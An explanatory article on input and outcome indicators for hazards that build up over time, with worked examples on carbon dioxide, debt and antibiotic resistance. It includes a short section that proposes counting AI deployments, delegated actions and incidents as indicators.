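# Leading Input Indicators and Lagging Outcome Indicators for Hazards That Accumulate

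## What are input indicators and outcome indicators?

An indicator is a measurement that stands in for something harder to observe. For example, a doctor can infer from a patient's temperature that the patient is probably ill. Governments, banks and scientists also use indicators to track hazards that accumulate, which grow by small additions over years until they do serious harm. These hazards include antibiotic resistance in bacteria, household and business debt, and carbon dioxide in the air.

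An input indicator measures what drives a hazard that accumulates, such as antibiotic doses sold, loans granted or tonnes of coal burned. An outcome indicator measures the resulting effect or harm, such as resistant infections, defaults or warming. People who wait for the harm may find that the hazard has grown too large to undo quickly, while people who act on the driver alone may spend money and effort on a danger that never arrives. It is an open question whether society's growing reliance on AI systems that act on people's behalf is a hazard of this kind, but if it is, the same choice between indicators applies.

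### Driver, stock and harm

The common structure is a chain with three links. A driver adds to a stock, and the stock, once large enough, produces harm.

| Hazard | Driver (input) | Stock (state) | Harm (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic resistance | Antibiotic doses used | Resistant bacteria in people and animals | Infections that resist treatment |
| Excess debt | New loans | Total debt outstanding | Defaults |
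| Climate change | Fossil fuel burned | Carbon dioxide in the air | Warming and the damage it does |

Measures of the middle column are state indicators: they show how much has accumulated between driver and harm.

Environmental agencies have used a longer version of this chain for decades. *Environmental indicators* (Smeets and Weterings, 1999) describes the version that the European Environment Agency uses. It runs from driving forces (population, consumption) to pressures (emissions, land use), the state of the environment, impacts on people and ecosystems, and finally society's response. The driver column above combines the first two steps. Smeets and Weterings concede that the real world is far more complex than any such chain, and the table above also simplifies. Unlike carbon dioxide, resistant bacteria reproduce and pass from person to person, so their number can grow without further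 antibiotic use. Debt is in between, since unpaid interest adds to it without a new loan.

### How a stock grows while its inflow falls

The driver is a flow, an amount per unit of time. What it feeds is a stock, an amount at a given moment. The two are related by simple bookkeeping:

stock next year = stock this year + inflow − removal

The stock grows in every year when inflow exceeds removal, whether the inflow is rising or falling. If a bath receives 10 litres of water a minute and drains 5, it gains 5 litres a minute. Turning the tap down by 7%, to 9.3 litres a minute, only slows the gain to 4.3 litres a minute. Holding the level steady requires cutting the inflow by half.

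Those proportions are roughly right for carbon dioxide, since oceans and plants take up about half of what people emit, and the pandemic created conditions close to those of the experiment. The recession cut carbon emissions by an estimated 7% in 2020. The concentration in the air still rose by 2.6 parts per million, to an average of 412.5, according to *Carbon dioxide levels are now higher than at anytime in the past*, an announcement by NOAA, the US agency that measures it. That was the fifth-largest annual rise in 63 years of records. Pieter Tans, a scientist at the agency, estimated that it would have been the largest without the slowdown, so the cut made the increase somewhat smaller but did not prevent it. Emissions, the input indicator, therefore improved markedly in a year when the concentration, the outcome indicator, rose unusually fast.

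An input indicator that covers only part of the inflow can fall while the whole inflow grows, as in the projections for 2026. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4% in emissions from fossil fuels, to 38.2 billion tonnes, and a concentration of 427.7 parts per million, 54% above the pre-industrial level. Emissions from land use, chiefly peat fires and forest degradation in south-east Asia, are projected to rise by more than fossil emissions fall, which takes the total from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. The part left out may also be the part measured least accurately, and Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) describes land-use emissions as harder to estimate than fossil ones.

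Removal also varies. Carbon Brief reports that the land sink, the carbon dioxide that plants and soils take up, weakened during the El Niño of 2023–24, reached its highest level on record in 2025, and will probably weaken again in 2027. Two years with identical emissions can therefore leave different amounts of carbon dioxide in the air. Removal is even harder to interpret for debt. A fall in total debt does not by itself show whether borrowers repaid, which is good news, or lenders wrote off loans that nobody will repay, which is the harm itself.

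### Place in the chain and timing

"Input" and "outcome" describe where a measure sits in a causal chain, while "leading" and "lagging" describe whether it moves before or after some chosen event. The second pair comes from the study of business cycles, where economists sort statistics by whether they turn before, with or after the economy as a whole. The two pairs are not synonyms, although many writers treat them as though every input led and every outcome lagged. This loose usage is common enough that Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, asked what lagging indicators lag behind.

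Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the event it is measured against, as credit shows. In the table above, outstanding debt comes before the harm. But the *Conference Board Leading Economic Index January 2022 Technical Notes* (2022), from a US business-research group, places outstanding commercial and industrial loans in its index of *lagging* indicators, along with consumer instalment credit relative to personal income. That index measures timing against turns in the business cycle, and loan volume moves late relative to those. Loan volume might still move early relative to a wave of defaults some years ahead, but that would have to be checked against the historical record.

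An input indicator leads a harm only on two conditions: the delay between driver and harm must be long, and the data must arrive promptly. If *d* is the delay from a change in the driver to the resulting harm, and *r* is the time that statisticians need to collect and publish the figure, then

lead time = *d* − *r*

at best, since a change is not always recognisable as soon as it appears in the data. Suppose that harm follows after ten years and the figure comes out after one. The lead time is nine years. Now suppose that harm follows after two months and the figure still takes a year. It arrives ten months too late, and the indicator lags the harm although it measures the harm's cause. (Whether nine years would be enough, and how often such a signal proves false, are matters of the quality of a warning and not of the kind of indicator.)

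Projecting data that aren't yet available can shorten *r*, but it makes the estimate less certain. The Global Carbon Project published its estimate for 2026 on 10 November 2026 by projecting the remaining weeks of the year. The projected change in fossil emissions ranged from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so even its direction was uncertain. The same edition also raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because researchers now think that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than they had supposed, as Carbon Brief explains. That revision is about twice the size of the decline projected for 2026.

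### The labels depend on the harm one has in mind

An indicator's place in the chain is also relative, because most chains continue past the last entry in a table. A default is an outcome of lending, but it is also an input to bank failures. A lender that cannot recover a loan takes the loss out of its own capital, which runs out when enough borrowers default. A regulator who worries about bank failures can therefore use defaults as an early sign of trouble. For a family that has lost its house over unpaid instalments, the same default is the outcome that needed preventing.

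Temperature is also both an outcome of emissions and an input to damage such as failed harvests and flooded coasts. Smeets and Weterings reasonably put it in two places. They list it as a state indicator, next to the concentration of carbon dioxide, but when they explain impacts, they describe rising temperature as an effect, followed by higher seas and possibly, finally, the loss of species.

Whether a measure is an input or an outcome indicator usually depends on the harm in question. Loan defaults, for example, are an outcome indicator for reckless lending and an input indicator for bank collapses, and a single monthly series can serve both purposes.

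### What each kind of indicator requires

Input indicators tend to move earlier than outcome indicators because causes precede effects. But a measurement of the driver means little by itself. Antibiotics cure people, loans finance houses and fuel heats homes, so treating a rise in any of them as a warning requires a causal theory of how much the driver adds to the stock, how fast the stock is removed, and how large it must be before harm follows.

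Each of those steps has a rate of conversion, and the rates change. Smeets and Weterings note that a growing economy can put less pressure on the environment if its technology becomes more efficient, and that the impact of a given state depends on the thresholds of the people or ecosystems exposed to it. A count of cars overstates the growth in emissions if each new car burns less fuel than the one it replaces. Effects can also be delayed. In *Frameworks for Environmental Assessment and Indicators at the EEA*, Stanners, Bosch and colleagues (2007) suggest plotting the nutrients that farms release against the nitrate found in surface waters, since the gap between the two curves can reveal "time bombs", pollution already released whose effects have yet to appear. They also warn that presenting two variables together assumes a connection between them, and that no indicator replaces a study of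 cause and effect. If the assumed connection doesn't exist, the input indicator gives no early warning of the outcome.

Outcome indicators depend less on theory than input indicators do. An infection that no available drug cures is a harm whatever one believes about its origin. But deciding what to do about the harm still requires a causal account. Borrowers default because they lose their jobs as well as because banks lent too freely, for example, and a count of defaults does not separate the two causes. Outcomes also appear later than inputs, sometimes after the stock has grown so large that even a sharp cut in the driver would leave years of harm to come.

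Stanners and colleagues observe that a new environmental problem gains political recognition mainly through measures of state and impact, such as fish dying in acidified Scandinavian lakes or summer smog in Paris and Athens. Attention shifts to drivers and pressures only once governments accept the problem and start designing measures against it. In principle, a few well-chosen state indicators could give advance notice, but Stanners and colleagues knew of few that were reliable and would also hold decision makers' attention. Early action is therefore difficult, since people seem slow to be persuaded by changes in drivers and pressures, which come first.

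### Three counts for AI

For AI there are three candidate counts: deployments, delegated actions and incidents.

A deployment is an AI system put into use by a person or organisation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines "AI system" broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A count of deployments can be a flow (systems newly put into use this month) or a stock (systems in use today), and the two may move in opposite directions when organisations retire old systems.

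A delegated action is a step that an AI system takes on someone's behalf and that changes something outside the conversation. Sending an email counts, but drafting one does not. This distinction is based on Stein (2026), *How are AI agents used?*, which studies the software tools available to AI agents (language models equipped to look things up and act). Stein separates action tools, which directly modify the world outside the model, from perception tools, which read data, and reasoning tools, which analyse it. Searching for concert tickets needs only a perception tool, while transferring cryptocurrency takes an action tool. Stein classifies the tools themselves, but a delegated action is a single occasion on which an agent uses one.

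The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system caused harm (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI incidents and related terms*). Harm includes injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or legal obligations, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as damage to property. The definition excludes near misses, which are events that could have led to harm but did not. The OECD calls these "AI hazards", a term it uses for both single events and dangers that build up over years.

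Suppose a company installs an AI agent in its accounts department, and the agent sends 4,000 payments over a month. That counts as one deployment and 4,000 delegated actions. If one payment goes to a fraudster and the company loses the money, that is one incident. If a clerk stops another payment to a fraudster before it goes through, that is one near miss.

In the chain of driver, stock and harm, deployments and delegated actions belong with the driver, and incidents belong with the harm. The stock between them would be something like society's reliance on AI systems, which has no obvious unit comparable to parts per million or dollars of debt. Incidents, like defaults, can also lead to something worse, and Perset and Aranda allow that smaller incidents may accumulate into a serious one.

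## When is a warning early and reliable enough to use?

A warning has to arrive while people can still prevent or reduce the harm, and it has to be right often enough to justify acting on it. Earlier warnings tend to be less reliable, because the evidence for a coming harm usually gets stronger as the harm gets closer.

### Lead time and response time

A warning's lead time is the time between the signal and the serious harm. The response time is how long it takes for people to notice the signal, decide what to do and act, and for the action to take effect. A warning is early enough if its lead time is longer than the response time.

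Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, apply this test to humanitarian schemes that release money when a weather forecast crosses a set threshold. An "anticipation gap", in their terms, exists when the quickest useful response takes longer than the period over which forecasts are confident enough to act on. Cyclones often leave only two or three days for action, and responses to them largely had this gap until relief organisations sped up their procedures. A gap also closes if forecasts improve, or if decision-makers agree to act on less certain forecasts and accept more false alarms.

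Deciding to act on a warning can take longer than acting on it. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2014) describes how the 2011 famine in southern Somalia followed eleven months of warnings, including an explicit famine warning three months ahead. The appeal for aid remained only 47% funded through several months of urgent warnings. Donors then brought the total above 100% of the original request within two months of the declaration of famine. Most of the money came too late, even though the warning was correct and early.

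When a hazard accumulates, the stock keeps growing while people are still cutting the driver, so the test of whether a warning is early enough also has to include the harm still to come after the cuts begin.

### A worked example

Imagine a hazard with an inflow of 1 unit in the first year, growing 10% a year, and no removal. After *t* years,

stock = (1.1^*t* − 1) / 0.1

Harm becomes visible at a stock of 30 and severe at 100. If nobody acts, the stock reaches those levels in years 14.5 and 25.2. Deciding on any response takes 5 years, and the response then cuts the inflow evenly to zero over 15 years.

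One group of people waits for the outcome indicator, visible harm. Another acts on the input indicator, as soon as the inflow has doubled.

| | Acting when inflow has doubled | Acting when harm is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the signal | 7.3 | 14.5 |
| Stock at the signal | 10 | 30 |
| Added during 5 years of deciding | 12 | 24 |
| Added during 15 years of cuts | 24 | 48 |
| Final stock | 46 | 102 |

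The amount added during the cuts is the area of a triangle whose height is the inflow when the cuts begin and whose base is the 15 years they take. In the right-hand column, inflow has reached 6.4 units a year by then, so the stock grows by half of 6.4 × 15, or 48 units. The people who waited for visible harm began cutting almost eleven years before the stock was due to reach 100, but it still ends above 100. When people act on the inflow instead, the stock ends at less than half the severe level. In both cases, with no removal, the stock then stays at its final level, and any harm it does each year continues.

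Counting years alone would have given the wrong answer here. The doubled inflow came 18 years before severe harm was due and the response took 20, so it seems to fail the test. It succeeds because even partial cuts slow the stock and push the date of severe harm back. For a hazard that accumulates, it is safer to run the test in units of stock:

stock at the signal + inflow while deciding + inflow during the cuts < severe level

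The late response narrowly fails in this version. Deciding in four years instead of five would have lowered the final stock to about 92, while taking six would have raised it to about 114. An outcome indicator can therefore be good enough for people who decide quickly.

Waiting for a sudden jump in an indicator can be as damaging as waiting for visible harm. In *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) looked for signs of regime shifts, which are abrupt changes in an ecosystem from one state to another. They found that their indicators rose steeply only once a shift had begun, often too late for managers to avert it. They recommend working out in advance which level of an indicator is critical.

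But critical levels are hard to know. Suppose that severe harm in the invented example begins at 200 instead of 100. If the response waits for visible harm, the stock still ends at 102, now well short of the severe level, so early action was not needed to prevent severe harm. Acting early also forgoes 56 units of inflow, and if those units are loans or courses of antibiotics, people would have had some use from them. In year 7.3 the inflow and the stock are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a theory of where the danger begins or a record of how similar episodes ended.

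### Hit rate and false alarm rate

Where such a record exists, two numbers summarise it. The hit rate is the share of harmful episodes that the indicator signalled beforehand. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless periods in which it gave a signal. How likely harm is after an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how often harm occurs. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, for example, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) report that a financial crisis began in about 4% of country-years in data on 42 countries since 1950.

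Take a base rate of 5%, a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. In 1,000 periods one would expect:

| | Harm follows | No harm follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms precede any harm. Bayes's rule, which turns the probability of an alarm given harm into the probability of harm given an alarm, gives the same result:

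P(harm | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

An indicator that catches four in five harmful episodes is therefore wrong about five times in six when it raises an alarm. Because harmless periods are nineteen times as common as harmful ones, even a modest false alarm rate produces many false alarms. An alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance of harm from 5% to 17%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 1.3%.

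People often confuse the false alarm rate (20% here) with the share of alarms that prove false (83%). *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018), a Bank for International Settlements note on early warning indicators, similarly warns against assuming that if an indicator flagged 66% of past banking crises, there is a 66% chance of a crisis when it signals one. In the bank's sample, that chance was about 50%, a figure that depends heavily on which few crises the sample contains. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report a lower rate for British flood advisories, with floods following 9 of 36 in one set of case studies.

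Both rates also depend on how long one waits before calling an alarm false, and a short window favours indicators that move late. BIS allows three years, so it at first counts a signal that comes on five or six years before a crisis as a false alarm, even if the danger was real throughout. This matters a great deal for slow hazards. In the worked example, inflow doubled 18 years before severe harm, and a three-year window would score that signal as wrong for most of that time.

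Estimating a hit rate requires a fair number of harmful episodes. Banking crises are rare, so the BIS pools data from many countries and applies the same thresholds to all of them, which ignores national differences. Researchers can't pool climates this way because there is only one atmosphere.

### AUROC

Using an indicator such as credit growth as a warning requires choosing a threshold at which it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful episodes but also sets off more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under this curve, called AUROC, is 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

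AUROC is the chance that the indicator was higher in a randomly chosen period before harm than in a randomly chosen period not followed by harm, with ties counting as half. For example, if the readings before two harmful episodes were 9 and 6, and the readings in four periods not followed by harm were 7, 5, 3 and 2, the reading before harm is higher in seven of the eight possible pairs. AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875.

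The single-threshold alarm in the table above has an AUROC of 0.80. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012) cites about the same score for the blood test widely used to screen for prostate cancer. That is a respectable score, but five out of six alarms were false. AUROC does not depend on the base rate. If harm were ten times rarer, at 0.5%, and the true and false positive rates stayed the same, AUROC would still be 0.80, but an alarm would mean only a 2% chance of harm. A high AUROC shows that an indicator ranks periods well, but not whether anyone should act on it.

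### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

Whether a 17% chance of harm justifies action depends on what is at stake. Let *C* be the cost of acting and *L* the loss that action avoids. Acting costs *C* whether or not the harm was on its way. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*, which is *pL* on average. So one should act when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose protection costs 10 million and avoids a loss of 100 million. The threshold for acting is then a 10% chance of loss, and the 17% chance after an alarm exceeds it. Over the 1,000 periods in the table, never acting costs 5 billion (50 losses) and always acting costs 10 billion. Acting on every alarm costs 3.3 billion, made up of 2.3 billion for protection and 1 billion for the ten missed episodes. This is the cheapest of the three policies, even though 190 of the 230 actions are unnecessary.

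The alarm changes the best decision only if *C*/*L* lies between 1.3% and 17%. Below that range it is better to protect all the time, and above it, to ignore the alarm. Greenwood and colleagues apply similar reasoning to financial crises and conclude that never acting is right only if false alarms are extremely, perhaps implausibly, costly compared with missed crises.

People who have to answer for a false alarm tend to want much more certainty than this. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report that British emergency responders thought only raising awareness was feasible if fewer than 70% of alerts would prove worthwhile. Dutch authorities evacuated about 200,000 people in 1995 and the dykes held, but that one outcome doesn't show whether the evacuation was a mistake. An authority that has never had a false alarm is probably waiting too long to act because, as Thompson and Gibbins point out,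 no forecast is perfect and any scheme based on forecasts will produce some false alarms.

The rule rests on several assumptions, though, and hazards that accumulate strain most of them.

The threshold assumes that action reliably avoids the loss *L*. Drehmann and Juselius instead allow action to prevent only a fraction of the damage. If protection in the example prevented half the loss, it would avoid 50 million instead of 100 million, the threshold would rise to 20%, and the 17% alarm would no longer justify protection. A response that comes too late avoids very little of the loss, so a warning that fails the timing test usually fails the cost test too.

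It also assumes that acting costs the same whether or not harm follows. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues add an extra cost for acting in vain, because someone has to return supplies to the warehouse and people may take the next warning less seriously. The costs and losses must also be known and comparable, which is hard when the losses include lives, and the probability must be right.

The rule minimises the average loss, which suits someone who faces many similar decisions and can absorb a bad year. Someone who mainly fears a very bad year has reason to accept more false alarms than the rule allows, as Stephenson (2025) shows in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*. In his example, a hazard strikes on one day in thirty, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average monthly loss is lowest at a false alarm rate of 8%, but the loss that only one month in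 a hundred exceeds is lowest at a rate of 23%. But Stephenson also finds that as events become extremely rare, a warning system lowers the average loss only if it hardly ever issues a warning.

Stephenson also assumes that each period is independent of the last and that the base rate stays constant. A stock violates both assumptions, because it carries over from year to year and this year's cuts change next year's danger. The rule therefore works reasonably well for a single decision about a slow hazard but poorly for a whole policy.

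Finally, the simple rule only covers acting now or not at all. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends it to include waiting. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* considers acting in stages, with a first step based on an early, less certain forecast and a second based on a later, more certain one.

Staging would work well in the stock example. Suppose people used the doubled inflow only as a cue to prepare, by drafting the rules and settling who decides, so that they needed one year instead of five to respond once harm was visible. The stock would then end near 67. Full early action would keep it to 46, but 67 is still safe whether severe harm begins at 100 or at 200, and staging gives up much less than full early action if the danger turns out to be distant.

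### What policymakers need from an indicator

Drehmann and Juselius, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, argue that an indicator of banking crises needs more than statistical accuracy to be useful to the officials who can make banks hold more capital.

They require a signal to come at least a year and a half to two years before a crisis, because banks get a year to comply with a higher capital requirement, the data arrive late, and officials like to watch a trend before acting. However, they accept one year in their own tests. They also require the signal to come no more than about five years ahead, because booms are popular, and officials who restrain one long before anything goes wrong face political pressure that can weaken their measures.

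The upper limit suits banking better than slower hazards. In the stock example, a response takes 20 years, so a signal that came at most five years ahead would be useless. But the political problem behind the limit applies to slower hazards too, and it gets worse as the necessary lead time grows.

Signals should also be stable. Officials change policy gradually, so an indicator that switches on and off is less useful than one that stays on. Drehmann and Juselius test this by calculating AUROC separately for each quarter before a crisis. Pooling five years together can make an indicator look more accurate than it is. Economic growth, for example, lost most of its apparent skill in the quarterly test.

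They also want an indicator that officials can interpret and that fits a coherent account of how crises arise, because policymakers supplement statistics with judgement and forecasters tend to override predictions that nobody can explain. This counts against an indicator that a computer has picked from hundreds of candidates only because it fits past data.

Accuracy remains necessary, but Drehmann and Juselius doubt that anyone knows the costs and benefits of intervention well enough to set the right threshold. They therefore compare indicators by AUROC, which summarizes accuracy across all thresholds. This is sensible for choosing an indicator, but an official who uses one must still pick a threshold, and so implicitly decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a crisis. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), the later version of their paper, still bases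 its tests on timing, stability and the uncertainty about costs.

### Prediction and causation

Nothing so far shows that reducing an indicator would reduce the harm. For example, sandbag sales probably rise before floods and might predict them quite well, but banning sandbags would not prevent floods.

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) argues that some decisions require only a prediction, while others require knowledge of cause and effect. In its example, one person sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, while another faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. A good forecast is enough to decide about the umbrella, but the rain dance is worth paying for only if dancing causes rain.

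Some responses to a slow hazard need only an indicator that predicts harm, while others work only if the indicator tracks a cause of it. Requiring banks to hold more capital is meant to absorb losses whatever their cause, so if it does, an indicator that only predicts losses can justify the measure. Restricting loans prevents losses only if the lending helps cause them. Greenwood and colleagues favour the view that over-optimistic expectations drive both the lending boom and the bust that follows. If they are right, a cap on one kind of loan might only move the borrowing elsewhere and leave the optimism and the danger largely unchanged.

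In the stock example, cutting the inflow slowed the stock's growth by arithmetic, and the stock was assumed to cause harm. With a real hazard, both causal links need evidence beyond a good record of prediction. That evidence might be a well-understood mechanism, an experiment, or a comparison between places that cut the driver and similar places that did not.

Acting on an indicator can also make it look less reliable. If a warning leads banks to build up capital and no crisis follows, the warning counts as a false alarm. Drehmann and Juselius acknowledge that a successful indicator would lose its predictive power in this way, and they rightly see no reason to abandon it on that ground. But an indicator also stops predicting crises when the economy changes and the old relationship breaks down. The hit rate and false alarm rate look equally bad in both cases, and only evidence of what the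 response achieved can distinguish them.

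## Does antibiotic consumption warn of resistant infections?

Antibiotic use looks like a promising input indicator because biologists understand how it produces resistance and European countries have counted doses for over two decades. In hospitals, heavier use tends to bring more resistance within a few months, but national figures take longer than that to appear. Resistant bacteria also spread in ways that have little to do with how many doses people take.

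### How antibiotic use favours resistant bacteria

In any large population of bacteria, a few may carry a mutation or a borrowed gene that lets them survive a particular antibiotic. When a patient takes the drug, it kills most of the others, including harmless ones in the gut. The survivors then have more room and food, and they multiply. They can reach other people through unwashed hands, hospital equipment or dirty water, and some can pass the resistance gene to other species of bacteria. Someone who has never taken the drug can therefore catch an infection that it will not cure. The THRESHOLDS study group, a network of epidemiologists, microbiologists and econometricians, argues in *On the threshold of controlling AMR* that this is why the total effect of antibiotic use has to be studied in whole populations. (AMR stands for antimicrobial resistance.)

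Resistance often has a price, which biologists call a fitness cost. Without the antibiotic, a resistant bacterium may grow or spread more slowly than its susceptible relatives. Whether resistance gains ground depends on which effect is larger. If the odds of resistance are the number of resistant bacteria for each susceptible one, a simple model is

monthly growth in the odds = (benefit per dose × doses used) − fitness cost

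Suppose that 1% of bacteria are resistant and the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria grows by 10% a month. Resistance takes 25 months to reach 10% and only another 23 to reach 50%. If doctors prescribe less, so that the ratio grows by 5% a month, resistance still rises, but takes 49 months to reach 10%. It falls only when antibiotic use drops below the level at which resistance helps the bacteria as much as it harms them. Even then, if the ratio shrinks by 2% a month, resistance takes more than three years to fall from 20% to 10%.

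These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out much. In the model, one strain eventually displaces the other, but the THRESHOLDS study group points out that susceptible and resistant strains coexist even under sustained, very heavy antibiotic use.

### The defined daily dose

A tablet of one antibiotic can contain many times more drug than a tablet of another, so statisticians convert sales into defined daily doses (DDDs). A DDD is the assumed average daily amount for an adult taking the drug for its main purpose. *Antimicrobial consumption in the EU/EEA (ESAC-Net)*, from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, gives average EU use in 2024 as 20.3 DDDs per 1,000 inhabitants per day, equivalent to about 2% of the population taking a standard dose on any given day. National averages ranged from 9.8 to 29.9. *Global trends in antibiotic consumption during 2016–2023 and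 future projections through 2030* (Klein, Impalli and colleagues, 2024) estimates worldwide use at 49.3 billion DDDs a year, or about 17 per 1,000 people per day.

The figures are based on packages sold or reimbursed, not doses taken. According to the European Environment Agency's *Total consumption of antibacterials for systemic use in humans*, reimbursement data omit antibiotics that people buy without a prescription or pay for themselves, while sales data may overstate consumption. Measuring use in defined daily doses also gives a day of ordinary penicillin the same weight as a day of a last-resort hospital drug. Total doses can therefore fall while use of the antibiotics that matter most for a particular kind of resistance rises.

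The most recent European figure is also hard to interpret. Consumption in 2025 was 5% below its 2019 level, according to Europa Press' *Europa registra un aumento de infecciones sanguíneas* (2026), but a year earlier ECDC had put consumption in 2024 at 2% above the 2019 level. Together, these figures imply a fall of about 7% in one year. Some of that fall may be real, but the two reports also imply slightly different 2019 values for the share of first-line drugs (61.3% and 61.1%), which suggests that ECDC has revised its older data. The starting year matters too. ECDC warns that its trends for 2020–24 are distorted because people took fewer antibiotics in the first two years of the pandemic, so a trend that starts then exaggerates later growth.

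### Comparisons between countries

Countries that use more antibiotics tend to have more resistance. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Global antibiotic consumption and regional antimicrobial resistance, 2010–21*, compared drug sales with resistance in 26 European countries and found that the two rose together. Ajulo, Awosile and Negatie (2024), in *Global antimicrobial resistance and use surveillance system (GLASS 2022)*, found the same in countries that report to the World Health Organization (WHO). Each additional DDD of penicillin-type drugs and cephalosporins went with 11–22% more resistant *E. coli* and *Klebsiella* in blood samples. (Both bacteria live in the gut and can cause dangerous infections elsewhere in the body.)

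These correlations are weak evidence that antibiotic use causes resistance. Wang and colleagues also found more resistance in warmer countries, and less in those with higher incomes and more spending on health care. A poor country may have both heavy antibiotic use and high resistance because its hospitals are crowded and its water is dirty. Resistance can also increase antibiotic use, since doctors often have to prescribe a second drug when the first fails against a resistant infection.

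Some other influences may matter more than consumption. CIDRAP's *Climate change could increase global levels of antimicrobial resistance, study finds* describes an analysis in which resistance rose with antibiotic use, air pollution, surface runoff and the share of medical costs that patients pay themselves, and was lower where governments spent more on health. Gavi's *Climate change fuels drug resistance in poor countries* reports projections in which sustainable development would cut future resistance by 5.1%, while reducing antibiotic use would cut it by only 2.1%. These figures depend on how much development and how large a cut in use the researchers assumed, so they do not prove that prescribing less is the weaker tool, but they do suggest that resistance could rise in a country even as consumption falls. *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (Shetty, 2026)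 also lists poor access to clean water and sanitation as a cause alongside careless prescribing. Travellers also carry resistant bacteria from places with high resistance to places with low use.

Researchers also need to follow the same place over months or years, because comparing countries at one moment can't show whether changes in antibiotic consumption come before changes in resistance.

### Month-by-month records in hospitals

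Hospitals are good places to do this, since they know which drugs they dispense and test many of their patients' bacteria. Laffont-Lozes, Larcher and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of dynamic regression time series models*, reviewed 28 hospital studies that used a method borrowed from economics. In its simplest form, the method fits an equation such as

resistance this month = *a* + *b* × resistance last month + *c* × use *k* months ago + error

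The researchers try different values of *k* and take the one that fits best as the estimated lag between use and resistance. In models covering several drugs at once, the lag was two to four months, and antibiotic use explained 19% to 96% of the variation in resistance.

That range is so wide that a hospital can infer little from it about its own data. For MRSA, a form of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists methicillin and related drugs, one British model explained 78% of the variation over five years, while a Taiwanese one explained 26% over seven. Use of one class of antibiotic can also drive resistance to another. Seven studies linked MRSA to earlier use of fluoroquinolones, a link that a hospital would have missed if it monitored only methicillin and related drugs.

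The good fit of these models may overstate how well antibiotic use predicts resistance. Many of the models include past resistance, and because resistance usually changes little from month to month, they can fit well even if antibiotic use contributes little. All 28 studies reported at least one statistically significant link, but a study that tests five drugs at six lags runs 30 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would be significant by chance. More importantly for early warning, fitting past data is easier than forecasting. Laffont-Lozes and colleagues found that few researchers had tested their models on data not used to fit them, and that the models seemed much better at describing past resistance than at predicting it. Without tests on new data, researchers cannot calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate.

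The short lag itself is better supported. *Systematic review of time lag between antibiotic use and rise* (Poku, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) covers 28 studies of hospital trends in Europe, most of which reported lags of 0 to 6 months. The two reviews share some studies, though, and the studies in the second reported whichever lag gave the strongest association. At least four of them also did not adjust for other antibiotics or for infection control, such as hand washing and isolating infected patients.

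If the lag is two to four months, the lead time depends almost entirely on how fast someone counts the doses. A hospital that checks its own pharmacy records every month has perhaps one to three months of warning. That is much less than the years by which credit growth can precede a banking crisis, but it may be enough to restrict a drug on one ward. National statistics give no lead time for these effects. ECDC published the 2025 consumption totals on 18 November 2026, more than ten months after the last doses they counted, and published the 2025 resistance figures on the same day.

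These lags describe how a month of heavy use affects the following months in a hospital where the resistant strain is usually already present. A new strain may take years to build up across a country, as in the model above. National consumption could in principle warn of that slower process, but monthly data from single hospitals cannot show whether it does.

### A level of use below which resistance does not grow

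If resistance has a fitness cost, moderate antibiotic use might do no harm. In *A nonlinear time-series analysis approach to identify thresholds*, López-Lozano, Lawes and colleagues (2019) looked for a threshold below which use did not increase resistance, using records from five European populations. Earlier hospital models generally assumed that each extra dose adds the same amount of resistance. López-Lozano and colleagues let the relationship change with the level of use, and in all five populations they found a minimum threshold above which resistance increased with use. The cases included MRSA in Northern Ireland, resistant *E. coli* in Spain and, in Hungary, resistant *Acinetobacter baumannii*, which mostly infects very ill hospital patients.

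*Identifying Targets for Antibiotic Use for the Management of Carbapenem-Resistant Acinetobacter baumannii* applies a nonlinear method of this kind to hospitals in Oman between 2015 and 2019. At the Royal Hospital, median use of third-generation cephalosporins, a widely used class of antibiotics, was 4.82 units, and the threshold was 5.87. Infections increased one month after use exceeded this threshold. Each additional unit of use added about 70% of the infection rate predicted for use below the threshold.

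A threshold like this would make consumption a much better warning. An increase from 6 to 7 would be a reason to act, while one from 4 to 5 would need no response, and an alarm set at the threshold would have gone off for only about a quarter of the period. But the threshold's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.39 to 7.64, or from 12% to 59% above median use, so the hospital may have crossed the true threshold fairly often or hardly ever. The model also explained only 38% of the variation in infections.

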